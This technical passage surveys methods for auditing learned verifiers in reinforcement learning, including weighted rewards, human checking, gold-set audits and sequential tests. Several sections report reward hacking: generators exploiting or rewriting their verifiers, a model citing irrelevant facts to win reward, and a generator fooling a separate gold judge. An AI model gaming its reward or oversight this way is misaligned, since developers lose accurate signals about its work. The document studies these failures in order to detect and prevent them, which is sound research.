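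The weighted reward should still be useful in co-training, with the verifier's current score as g. Its average equals the true reward whatever scores the verifier gives, so a more lenient verifier adds noise but does not raise the average reward for wrong solutions. In the first worked example, the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 50%. With the weighted reward and 5% of responses checked, the average reward for a wrong solution would stay at 0, while the variance from checking would rise from 3.8 to 9.5.

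This holds only if the verifier's score does not depend on whether the developer checks that particular response. Wang therefore uses scores from a model fitted to earlier data. In co-training, the steps could go in this order:

1. The verifier scores every response, and the algorithm stores the scores.
2. The developer checks a random sample.
3. The algorithm computes the weighted rewards from the stored scores and updates the generator, treating the scores as fixed numbers.
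4. The verifier trains on the checked responses.

Training the verifier before computing the rewards could bring back some of the undeserved reward for wrong answers. Suppose the verifier memorises the checked answers, so that its score for a checked wrong answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while similar unchecked answers stay at 0.9. The checked wrong answer then gets a reward of 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = −9.5, and the average reward for a wrong answer is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × (−9.5) = 0.38 instead of 0.

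The correction protects the generator's reward but does not make the verifier accurate. If a developer later uses the verifier without outside checks, for example to choose among finished proofs, its errors fully affect the results. These experiments measured only how many labels are needed to correct the generator's reward, and training an accurate verifier may take quite a different number.

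## Choosing which outputs get a human or other costly check

A developer who can afford only a few outside checks can check randomly chosen outputs to get an unbiased estimate of how often the verifier is wrong. Checking outputs that look suspicious finds more errors for the same money, and the developer can use those to retrain the verifier. But suspicious outputs are not typical of the rest, so checking them cannot replace checking a random sample.

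### Why targeted checks exaggerate the error rate

Suppose a verifier accepts 1,000 solutions, of which 140 are wrong. Repeated runs of the verifier disagreed on 100 of the solutions, and 50 of those are wrong. Of the other 900, 90 are wrong. The developer can pay for 100 checks.

| Suspicious solutions checked | Other solutions checked | Errors found (average) | Share of checked solutions that are wrong | Standard error after weighting |
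|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 (random choice) | About 90 | 14 | 14% | 3.3 points |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 30% | 3.7 points |
| 80 | 20 | 42 | 42% | 6.0 points |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 50% | No estimate possible |

With 80 checks on suspicious solutions, a developer who reported the share of checked solutions found wrong would give an error rate of 42%, three times the true one. Dividing each error by its chance of selection corrects this, as in the weighted reward of the previous section. A suspicious solution has an 80% chance of selection, so an error there counts as 1.25 errors. Any other solution has a chance of 20 in 900, so an error there counts as 45. The total is then on average 40 × 1.25 + 2 × 45 = 140, the true number of errors.

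The weighted estimate is noisy because it depends heavily on about two errors that each count as 45. Splitting the checks evenly is a better compromise in this example because it finds twice as many errors as random choice with almost the same precision.

As the previous section noted, weighting cannot correct for items that have no chance of selection. If all the checks go to suspicious solutions, the other 900 have no chance of being checked. They contain 90 of the 140 errors, including any that the verifier misses on every run.

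### Using the verifier's drift to choose

Chen and Pan's image generator both exploited and rewrote its own verifier. The researchers then tested a fix that locks the verifier to prevent rewriting and sends a few images to outside judges to counter exploitation.

1. For the first 250 training steps, the verifier uses the generator's changing weights. The algorithm then saves a locked copy, which scores all later images.
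2. The shared weights keep changing, so a moving copy of the verifier still exists. For each image, the algorithm computes the gap h, the moving copy's score minus the locked copy's.
3. The generator makes 12 images per prompt. When the running average of h² is high compared with recent steps, the algorithm sends the three images with the highest h to the outside judges, the same three preference models as before.
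4. The judges' scores, converted to a common scale, replace the internal scores of those three images.
5. The other nine images receive a correction, b₀ + b₁h, fitted to the differences between outside and internal scores on checked images. In training b₁ was negative, so the most inflated images lost the most.

Sending three of 12 images on a quarter of the steps covers 1 in 16 images. Chen and Pan also had the locked verifier score several noisy versions of each image, which makes the verifier harder to exploit. The table gives GenEval scores for both generators.

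| Training method | Images checked | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 49.5 | 73.0 |
| Locked verifier only | None | 44.9 | 69.4 |
| Locked verifier, evenly spread checks | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 75.5 |
| Same, with noisy versions scored | 1 in 16 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| Same, with targeted checks and correction | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 79.2 |
| Noisy versions, evenly spread checks | 1 in 32 | 55.6 | 76.1 |
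| Noisy versions, targeted checks and correction | 1 in 32 | 57.5 | 77.4 |
| The three outside judges only | All | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| A separate vision-language model only | All | 56.0 | 76.8 |

Locking alone removed 89% of the extra damage from shared weights, but the generator still ended up worse than before training. Outside checks without the lock also reduced the damage, but when coverage was low they worked less well than checks with the lock, because they had to counter both rewriting and exploitation.

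Most of the recovery came from having outside checks at all. Evenly spread checks on 1 image in 16 raised Scale-RAE's score by 9.5 points over locking alone, and targeting and the correction together added another 1.7 points. The advantage of targeting and the correction grew as fewer images were checked. With checks on 1 image in 32, the targeted version scored within about a point of evenly spread checks on 1 in 16.

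More checks from an imperfect source are not always better. Using the three judges on every image gave a lower score than using them on 1 in 16. The judges' own ratings rose much more when they checked every image, which suggests that the generator had learned to produce images they rate highly.

The gap h doesn't measure any bias the verifier had before the lock, because that bias affects both copies equally and cancels out. A developer could try the same comparison with a co-trained language-model verifier and an older copy of it, but that verifier is supposed to change. A large gap could mean that it has drifted or that it has learned to recognise something the old copy missed, and only an outside check would show which.

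### Labels that would change the most

Another approach is to buy labels where they would most change what the generator learns. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, call this problem reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards (RLAVR). Their generator writes eight solutions to each problem, and problems without a bought label can use the majority answer as a pseudo-label. They measure the value of a true label by the corrective advantage gap,

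gap = ‖A − Ã‖

where A lists the eight GRPO advantages under the true label, Ã lists them under the pseudo-label, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares.

| Majority answer | Other solutions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Any | 0 |
| Wrong, given by all eight | None | 0 |
| Wrong, given by four | All wrong | 2.83 |
| Wrong, given by seven | One right | 5.66 |

In the last row, the true label reverses every advantage, which gives the largest possible gap for eight solutions. But seven of the eight solutions agree, so this problem would probably be missed if problems were selected for labeling by how much their solutions disagree.

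Computing the gap requires the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to estimate the gap from the generator's internal activations, the spread of its answers and the length of its solutions. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right. The 10% to 25% of problems it rates most reliable keep their pseudo-labels. For the others, the second classifier estimates how many minority solutions are right, and hence the expected gap. The problems with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of all problems, get true labels. The generator doesn't train on the rest. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

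| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, where answers disagree most | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20%, with the largest true gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| 100% | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE beat random choice by 2.8 to 8.1 points, but the random version trained on every pseudo-label, including the wrong ones, while CARE dropped more than half of the problems. CARE even beat selection by the true gap, so some of its advantage must come from dropping bad pseudo-labels. The other methods also improved when they trained only on the labels they had requested. Selection still helped, since CARE got worse when the researchers replaced its second classifier with a random choice.

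CARE could also miss some errors permanently. Its classifiers learn from newly labelled problems, which are ones they rated unreliable. If they wrongly rate a problem as reliable, it gets no label and the mistake goes uncorrected. Assigning a small share of the labels to randomly chosen problems would expose such mistakes.

### When concentrating checks did not help

In the arithmetic task from the previous section, Wang compared two ways of using checks to pick the best of nine saved checkpoints. The first divided the checks equally. The second worked in six rounds, dropping any checkpoint that was clearly worse than the leader and using the remaining checks on the others. The second method did slightly worse at all five total numbers of checks tested. With 64 checks, it chose a checkpoint 3.2 percentage points below the best one, compared with 2.8 for equal division. With 1,024 checks,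 both gaps were below 1 point. Sixty-four checks are only about seven per checkpoint, probably too few to rule out any of them early.

Targeting also made little difference to training. One version of the weighted reward used more frequent checks where the proxy was expected to be further from the truth, and divided by each response's own chance of selection. At a 5% checking rate, accuracy averaged over the run was 94.2%, compared with 93.8% for uniform checks. At a 20% rate, the figures were 95.2% and 95.3%. Targeting helps more when errors are less widespread than this proxy's flaw and the developer has a good indication of where they are.

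### How often expert graders agree

Human checkers make errors, which limits what their checks can achieve. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges with olympiad experience mark 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so e is about 5%.

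That average understates how often judges accept flawed proofs, the error that matters most for a lenient verifier. Most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. If all of them arose this way, and 57% of the proofs were flawed, as in the whole collection, each judge accepted about 9% of the flawed proofs. The true figure could be higher, because when two judges overlook the same error, it doesn't show up as a disagreement.

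Agreement is lower on research-level mathematics. *IMProofBench* (2025) compared 144 pairs of judgments on solutions to 18 questions. On a four-point scale of progress, graders gave the same mark 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time. They agreed on whether the final result was correct in 93.7% of cases, but agreed on whether the logic was faulty in only 66.7%. In some pairs, the second grader failed a solution because they did not know that a theorem it cited exists. The benchmark's regular graders know their questions better, so they should make this mistake less often.

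Careful grading is slow. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 52 annotators marked every step of 200 solutions to olympiad problems. A solution took on average 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. At that rate, grading and reviewing 100 solutions takes about 250 hours. Dekoninck and colleagues' judges averaged roughly 15 proofs a day each, but they gave only a verdict and a short justification.

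### Graders who defer to the verifier

Showing graders the verifier's criticism saves time, as it did for the mathematicians who labelled proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2, but it can also pass on the verifier's mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this with people checking facts in cases where their AI assistant was unsure. Showing them the assistant's verdict helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, with no overall gain. Showing only the evidence the assistant had found raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right and had no significant effect when it was wrong.

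Partway through grading, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges a model's list of possible problems in each proof, without a verdict. Judges reported working faster and finding errors more accurately. The judges' agreement with the same model's verdicts did not change significantly, so the researchers concluded that the lists had not biased them. The researchers still left the lists out of experiments in which a model judge had selected the proofs.

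Shared criticism can also make graders agree more without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a paper based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but they illustrate why agreement between graders who share a critique is weak evidence that they are right.

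Planted errors measure deference more directly. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, inserted errors into the judge's output and asked experts whether they agreed with it. The experts rejected only 44% of the planted errors, along with 10% of the correct outputs. These rates may not carry over to catching wrong criticisms of proofs, which is a different task.

Graders' deference to the verifier is especially harmful in an audit for joint drift. If the verifier becomes lenient and graders follow it, the audit will find few errors and the verifier will seem to agree well with experts.

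### A procedure for human checks

These findings suggest the following procedure for proofs.

1. Draw the random share first, then choose targeted items from the rest. Record every item's chance of selection.
2. Add some proofs with known verdicts, both sound and flawed. The flawed ones should include natural errors that several experts have confirmed, because inserted errors may be easier to spot.
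3. Match graders to subjects. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, assigned its 48 experts only to problems in the areas in which they publish.
4. Hide the verifier's verdict, any other grader's mark and the reason for selecting the item. A grader who knows that an item looked suspicious may expect an error.
5. Record a first grade, then show the verifier's criticism and let the grader revise. Comparing the two grades on items with known verdicts shows whether the criticism helps or misleads.
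6. Give a share of the items to a second grader who works independently, including some that the first grader passed. Send disagreements to a third expert, as *QEDBENCH* did.

Graders also need a common standard for gaps and omissions. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts first graded the same 108 solutions, discussed their disagreements and refined the grading rules. For the same purpose, Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about 35% of the proofs in their pilot phase.

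Judges should be free to abstain, but a developer who drops the items they abstain on will lose mostly hard items from the random sample. If judges find errors in 10 of 100 random items and abstain on another 10 of the 100, the sample's error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, even if every grade is right.

### What a check is worth when the grader is often wrong

Suppose that on hard proofs a grader fails 60% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones.

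| Proofs that are really flawed | Proofs the grader fails | Failed proofs that are really flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 40% |
| 30% | 25% | 72% |
| 50% | 35% | 86% |

In the first row, most of the errors the grader reports aren't real. Training the verifier on these labels would teach it to reject sound proofs. If two such graders worked independently and the developer counted a proof as flawed only when both rejected it, 80% of the proofs counted would really be flawed, but the pair would catch only 36% of the flawed proofs. The labels are more reliable in the third row because flawed proofs are more common there, which is another advantage of targeted checks.

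The grader can still be useful for estimating the error rate. If planted items have established the two rates, the previous section's correction for a faulty check gives

share flawed = (share failed − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10)

The denominator is the grader's J, which is 0.5 here. Because of the added noise, reaching the same precision takes roughly 1/J² times as many checks, or four times as many. With the detection rates from *EduPanel*, J would be 0.34 and it would take about nine times as many.

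Many quick checks can still be better than a few slow ones for this purpose. In 250 hours, a team could do 1,000 checks of 15 minutes each or 100 of two and a half hours. Suppose the quick checks have the error rates above, while the slow ones catch 95% of flawed proofs and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. If 10% of the proofs are flawed, the standard error of the estimated share of flawed proofs is about 2.3 percentage points with quick checks and 3.9 with slow ones. The slow checks are much better for training labels, however.

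This calculation depends on the grader's error rates staying the same. Suppose the generator's mistakes become subtler, so that the grader catches only 40% of flawed proofs. If 30% of proofs are flawed, the grader fails 19% of all proofs, and the formula estimates that only 18% are flawed. The developer would miss much of the decline in quality. The planted items must therefore get harder as the generator improves. If graders fail flawed and sound proofs equally often, J is zero and no number of their checks will help. The developer then needs another source of ground truth, such as a formal proof or a counterexample that anyone can check.

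## Auditing the verifier on a held-out gold set

An audit measures the verifier on a gold set of labelled solutions kept out of training. The problems have to be kept out too, because testing on new solutions to familiar problems overstates the verifier's accuracy. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions and tested them on new solutions to both old and new mathematics problems. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges did worse on the new problems, by 2.1 to 10.2 percentage points. If one network is both generator and verifier, training it to solve a gold problem could also leak that problem to the verifier.

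The developer also needs a separate set for picking checkpoints. If nine checkpoints are equally good and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 points, the highest measurement will overstate that checkpoint's true accuracy by about 3 points on average. The people who label gold items should not see the verifier's verdict, since graders tend to defer to it.

### A fixed part and a fresh part

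The fixed part of the gold set consists of stored solutions and their labels. The developer runs the current verifier on them every round. Since the solutions never change, a lasting change in the results means the verifier has changed. A fixed set of 300 image pairs exposed rewriting in Chen and Pan's image generator in this way.

The fresh part of the gold set is a random sample of the current generator's latest solutions to held-out problems, newly labelled. It tests whether the verifier is still accurate on the solutions it now grades. Singh and colleagues trained nine judges on solutions from older, weaker generators. All nine were less accurate on solutions from newer, stronger generators, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, a drop that a fixed set of old solutions would not have revealed.

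| Error rates on the fixed part | Error rates on the fresh part | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No sign of drift |
| Higher | Higher | The verifier has changed for the worse |
| Steady | Higher | The generator's errors have become subtler, or it has found an exploit |
| Higher | Steady | The verifier has forgotten errors that the generator no longer makes |

After an audit, the developer can move the fresh solutions into the verifier's training data, as long as their problems never return to the gold set. Alternatively, the developer can add some of the solutions to the fixed part, which otherwise gradually becomes less like the generator's current work. Results for the original fixed items should then stay separate so that they remain comparable over time.

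### What to report each round

The first worked example, in which a verifier became more lenient, shows why a developer needs several measures.

| Measure | Start | Verifier more lenient | Generator better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average internal reward | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gold accuracy of the generator | 40% | 40% | 66% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
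| Precision (share of accepted solutions that are correct) | 75% | 55% | 90% |
| Internal reward minus gold accuracy | +8 points | +26 points | 0 points |

Precision is easy to measure because only accepted solutions need labels. But a better generator also raises it, so precision can go up while the verifier gets worse. The gap between reward and gold accuracy can also mislead, because false positives and false negatives cancel each other out. The zero in the last column is an example, since the verifier still accepts 20% of wrong solutions.

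If the verifier gives scores between 0 and 1, the report should include calibration. The developer groups solutions by score and compares each group's average score with the share that is correct. With 100 solutions in a group that is about 80% correct, that share has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a few wide groups are more useful than many narrow ones.

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates with intervals, measured on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also ask for the share of invalid responses and for results from deliberate attempts to fool the verifier. Those results belong in a separate table because they do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

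### How many labels an audit needs

To compare false-positive rates p₁ and p₂ in two rounds, a developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

wrong solutions in each round. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Rates to tell apart | Wrong solutions needed per round |
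|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 36 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |

Only wrong solutions count towards these numbers. Finding 680 of them requires labelling about 1,700 random solutions if the generator is right 60% of the time, and about 6,800 if it is right 90% of the time. When each proof takes an expert an hour to label, a developer can realistically detect only large changes on the fresh part.

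The fixed part needs fewer items because the same solutions appear in both rounds, so only changed verdicts matter. Suppose the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 15% because the verifier newly accepts 7% of the wrong solutions and newly rejects 2%. About 280 wrong solutions are then enough to detect the rise with 80% power, and they don't need to be labeled again.

Several solutions to one problem provide less information than the same number of solutions to different problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight solutions to the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of this. With that correlation and eight wrong solutions per problem, the developer would need 1 + 7 × 0.53, or 4.7, times as many wrong solutions, about 3,200 instead of 680. It is therefore usually better to label one solution per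 problem.

A verifier that makes no errors on the gold set may still make some elsewhere. If it rejects all of 300 wrong solutions, the upper 95% bound on its false-positive rate is the p for which (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, or about 1%. Even a 1% rate can be dangerous if the generator can learn to trigger those errors.

### Testing in every round

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of rounds where nothing has changed. Over 20 independent rounds of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Looking repeatedly within a round and stopping at the first significant result also raises the false-alarm rate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), ordinary bounds kept to their stated 10% false-alarm rate for a single check but quickly exceeded it under continuous monitoring.

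If the developer knows there will be 20 rounds, the simplest way to limit false alarms from repeated testing is to test each round at a significance level of 0.05/20, or 0.25%. Distinguishing a 10% false-positive rate from a 15% one with 80% power then requires about 1,300 wrong solutions per round.

Another remedy is testing by betting, which remains valid however often the developer checks the results. Suppose the developer wants an alarm if the false-positive rate exceeds 10%. A running total, called the wealth, starts at 1. The developer multiplies it by 1.5 each time the verifier accepts a wrong gold solution and by 0.944 each time the verifier rejects one. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the true rate is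 15%, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 250 wrong solutions, and if it is 50%, after roughly 20.

The wealth shrinks while the verifier is working well, so later drift takes longer to detect. After 100 wrong solutions at a false-positive rate of 5%, the wealth is typically about 0.03, and a later rise in the rate takes about twice as long to detect as it would have at the start. In a run of 20 rounds, the developer can instead set aside a twentieth of the starting wealth for a new bet in each round, and raise the alarm when the total wealth reaches 20. To trigger the alarm alone, a bet must grow 400-fold, from 0.05 to 20. This also takes about twice as many solutions, but the delay does not increase with the time the verifier has been working well.

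A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimation. It gives a new interval after every label, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the interval after n labels is the observed rate plus or minus

b_n = √(ln(2/δ_n) / (2n)), where δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²)

Here δ is the total chance of error, and the δ_n add up to δ over all n. At n = 680 and δ = 0.05, the interval is ±11 points, compared with about ±2 for an ordinary interval around a rate of 10%. Betting gives much narrower sequences. As *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes, the developer bets against every candidate value in both directions and keeps the values that no bet has yet ruled out.

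These sequences estimate a fixed quantity, but a co-trained verifier's error rate can change every round. They are therefore best suited to a single round, where the developer can stop labelling once the interval is narrow enough. The bet against "at most 10%" works across rounds because it does not assume a constant rate.

Valid repeated testing requires extra labels. In experiments on detecting changes in data streams, *Evidence Before Expansion* (2026) found that valid methods took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long to decide clear cases. In cases exactly on the decision boundary, ordinary repeated intervals led to an arbitrary decision in 64% of runs, while the valid methods deferred the decision in 90% to 97%.

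### Combining gold labels with the verifier's own scores

Unlabelled solutions can make an audit more precise, even though the verifier that scores them is under suspicion. Prediction-powered inference uses the gold labels to estimate how far the verifier's scores are off on average, then subtracts this error from its average score on a much larger set:

estimated accuracy = average verdict on unlabelled solutions − average of (verdict − truth) on gold solutions

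Suppose the lenient verifier accepts 66% of 10,000 unlabelled solutions. In a random gold sample of 500, 212 solutions are correct and the verifier accepts 345. It therefore overstates accuracy by (345 − 212)/500, or 26.6 points, so the corrected estimate is 66 − 26.6 = 39.4%. The gold labels alone would give 42.4%, which is further from the true 40% because the sample happened to contain too many solutions that the verifier accepts.

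The correction can also add noise, so a tuned version gives the verifier's scores less weight when they are less informative. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, with unlimited unlabelled solutions, the tuned version makes each gold label as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) gold labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the verifier's verdict and the truth. The paper also proves that no other unbiased method does better with yes-or-no verdicts and a random gold sample. The values for the worked example are as follows.

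| | Value of one gold label, plain version | Value of one gold label, tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.56 | 1.89 |
| Verifier more lenient | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| Generator better | 1.68 | 1.97 |

The gain is smallest when the verifier has drifted, which is when the developer most needs a precise estimate. A developer who chose the number of gold labels assuming a gain of 1.89 would then have too few.

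Dorner and colleagues also prove that the gain is at most a factor of 2 if the verifier agrees with the truth no more often than the generator is right. In their experiments, larger gains from yes-or-no verdicts appeared only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The gain can be zero even with high agreement. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 90% of the incorrect ones. The verifier agrees with the truth on 82% of solutions, and its acceptance rate equals the generator's accuracy, but its verdicts contain no information about which solutions are correct.

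An older method, which the previous section applied to faulty graders, uses known error rates to convert an acceptance rate into an accuracy. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. As with graders, it fails if the error rates have changed. Applying the starting rates to the lenient verifier gives (0.66 − 0.20)/0.70, or 66% accuracy, when the true accuracy is 40%. Both methods need gold labels for randomly chosen solutions from the current round, of the same kind as the unlabelled ones.

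Auditors can further reduce the number of labels they need by choosing which solutions to label and weighting the results to correct for that choice. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combined this approach with a confidence sequence and applied it to a set of human preferences between chatbots. They needed about 870 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

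The solutions chosen for labelling should include ones on which the verifier is confident, as well as ones on which it is unsure. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use betting to decide whether an updated model is better, worse or within a set tolerance of the old one. The common rule of concentrating labels on uncertain cases needed more labels as their judge became more accurate. The rule rarely labels confident cases, so each such label carries a large weight, and the bets have to stay small in case a label contradicts the judge. Their method labels a case more often the further its true outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. For a verifier that may have become lenient, this means checking many of the solutions it confidently accepts.

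### An audit with an exact standard of truth

Gold labels are usually imperfect, which makes it hard to test whether an audit can predict the harm from training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoids this problem with a task in which a program computes the truth exactly. In this task, a set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten facts, such as the user's role. A model explains each decision, and the true reward depends on whether the explanation cites the facts that determined the decision. The program can find these facts by checking all 124,416 possible situations.

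The researchers built flawed verifiers of seven kinds and audited them without using the model that they would train. They took 60 situations and wrote explanations with known faults, such as leaving out facts or citing all ten. They then measured two quantities:

- Selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half.
- The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward. A verifier with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

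A developer can compute both the selection error and the signed gap from an ordinary gold set. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the selection error between correct and wrong solutions is half the sum of its false-accept and false-reject rates. In the worked example, the selection error rises from 0.15 to 0.30 and the signed gap from +0.08 to +0.26.

Next, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. Training with the exact reward raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Damage is how far the true score falls below 0.871, so damage above 0.14 means the model ended up worse than before training. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

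| What the flawed verifier does | Selection error | Signed gap | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only that the cited facts guarantee the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Checks only that the needed facts are present | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.179 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.158 |
| Misreads each fact with 5% probability | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.051 |
| Misreads each fact with 15% probability | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.193, 0.223 |
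| Misreads each fact with 30% probability | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.230 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | −0.003, 0.031 |
| Confuses similar facts | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.027, 0.065 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.006 |

Verifiers did little damage when their selection error was below 0.1 and a lot otherwise. The sign of the error helped predict the kind of failure. With the first two verifiers, the model learned to cite extra facts because it lost no reward for doing so. Random misreading weakened the training signal without encouraging any particular trick. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every explanation full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

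Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the results as

damage ≈ β × selection error × u

where u is the share of steps in which explanations in the same group received different rewards. A short pilot run can estimate u. The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, and the formula explained over 90% of the variation in damage by their measure. They conclude that optimism is 2.3 times as harmful for the same amount of misranking that reaches the model. That comparison depends on including u. In the table, the first verifier and the one with 15% misreading have similar selection errors and did similar damage.

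The researchers also measured these selection errors and fitted the formula only after the original training runs. When they repeated the work with different software and two models, the size of the damage did not replicate. The first verifier did damage in all ten new runs, but only between 0.017 and 0.096. Both values of β fell by more than two-thirds. A developer can therefore use this kind of audit to rank verifiers and anticipate how they will fail, but not to forecast how much training will reduce quality.

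The signed gap can also depend on the texts in the audit. The language-model judge scored the prepared explanations too low but the untrained model's own explanations too high, at 0.884 when the true figure was 0.731. The audit detected the weakness for extra facts because the researchers had included explanations that cited everything, and it would have missed a trick that nobody had anticipated.

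### How a gold audit can miss drift

To detect leaks, the developer can search the training data for gold problems and close variants, and write some new problems of similar difficulty every few rounds. If the verifier does clearly better on the old problems than on the new ones, a leak is a likely cause.

A gold set that is too easy can hide a serious decline in the verifier's accuracy. Suppose 90% of the wrong gold solutions have obvious errors and 10% have subtle ones. The verifier accepts 2% of the obvious errors throughout, but its acceptance of subtle ones rises from 20% to 60%. The overall false-positive rate rises only from 3.8% to 7.8%. Splitting the results by difficulty would expose the change.

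A single summary score can hide damage too. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access rules. One model, which had learned to cite extra facts, had the highest overall score because it rarely left out a fact that mattered, although many of the facts it cited were irrelevant. Reporting omissions and irrelevant citations separately revealed the problem.

Labels that share the verifier's blind spots are harder to detect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of AI agents and the judges that evaluate them, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 items in a code-quality test. A model from the same family as the judge, calibrated on those scores, labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement was between related models.

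Suppose a verifier accepts 200 of 1,000 wrong solutions, and the gold labels come from a related model that marks 150 of those 200 as correct. The audit then counts only 850 wrong solutions, of which the verifier accepted 50, and reports a false-positive rate of 6% instead of 20%. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around 6% without correcting the error.

Adding more model judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provided only about as much independent information as two. In another study they review, a generator trained against reasoning models also learned to fool the separate model used as the gold judge.

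The best protection against mistakes shared by the gold labels and the verifier is to have a different kind of source, such as a proof assistant or an independent expert, recheck a random sample of the labels. The sample has to include items on which the label and the verifier agree, because all 150 shared mistakes in the example are in that group.

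## Whether anchors on easy problems protect hard ones

Trusted labels are plentiful for problems that people find easy, but a developer needs the verifier most on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, note that even people with doctorates, or studying for them, get some specialised physics questions wrong up to 40% of the time. Most anchors will therefore be fairly easy problems, and the developer has to hope that they also keep the verifier accurate on hard ones. Researchers call this kind of transfer easy-to-hard generalisation.

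### Evaluators trained on easy mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested the idea on the MATH dataset, which has five difficulty levels. They used questions, solutions and answers from levels 1 to 3, but only the questions from levels 4 and 5. They trained evaluators on the easy problems, mainly to predict whether each step of a solution is correct, then applied these evaluators to problems at every level.

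The evaluators were useful for choosing among finished solutions. Weighting each solution's vote by the evaluator's score beat an ordinary majority vote, and by more on hard problems than on easy ones. For code, an evaluator trained on introductory programming tasks chose the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model, which raised the share of interview-level tasks solved from 3.3% to 10.7%.

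The gains were much smaller when the evaluator supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of test problems that a 7-billion-parameter generator solved, starting from two sets of training data.

| Reinforcement learning | Easy problems, PRM800K | Hard problems, PRM800K | Easy problems, MetaMath | Hard problems, MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
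| On easy problems, with the answer key | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| On all problems, with the evaluator's scores | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

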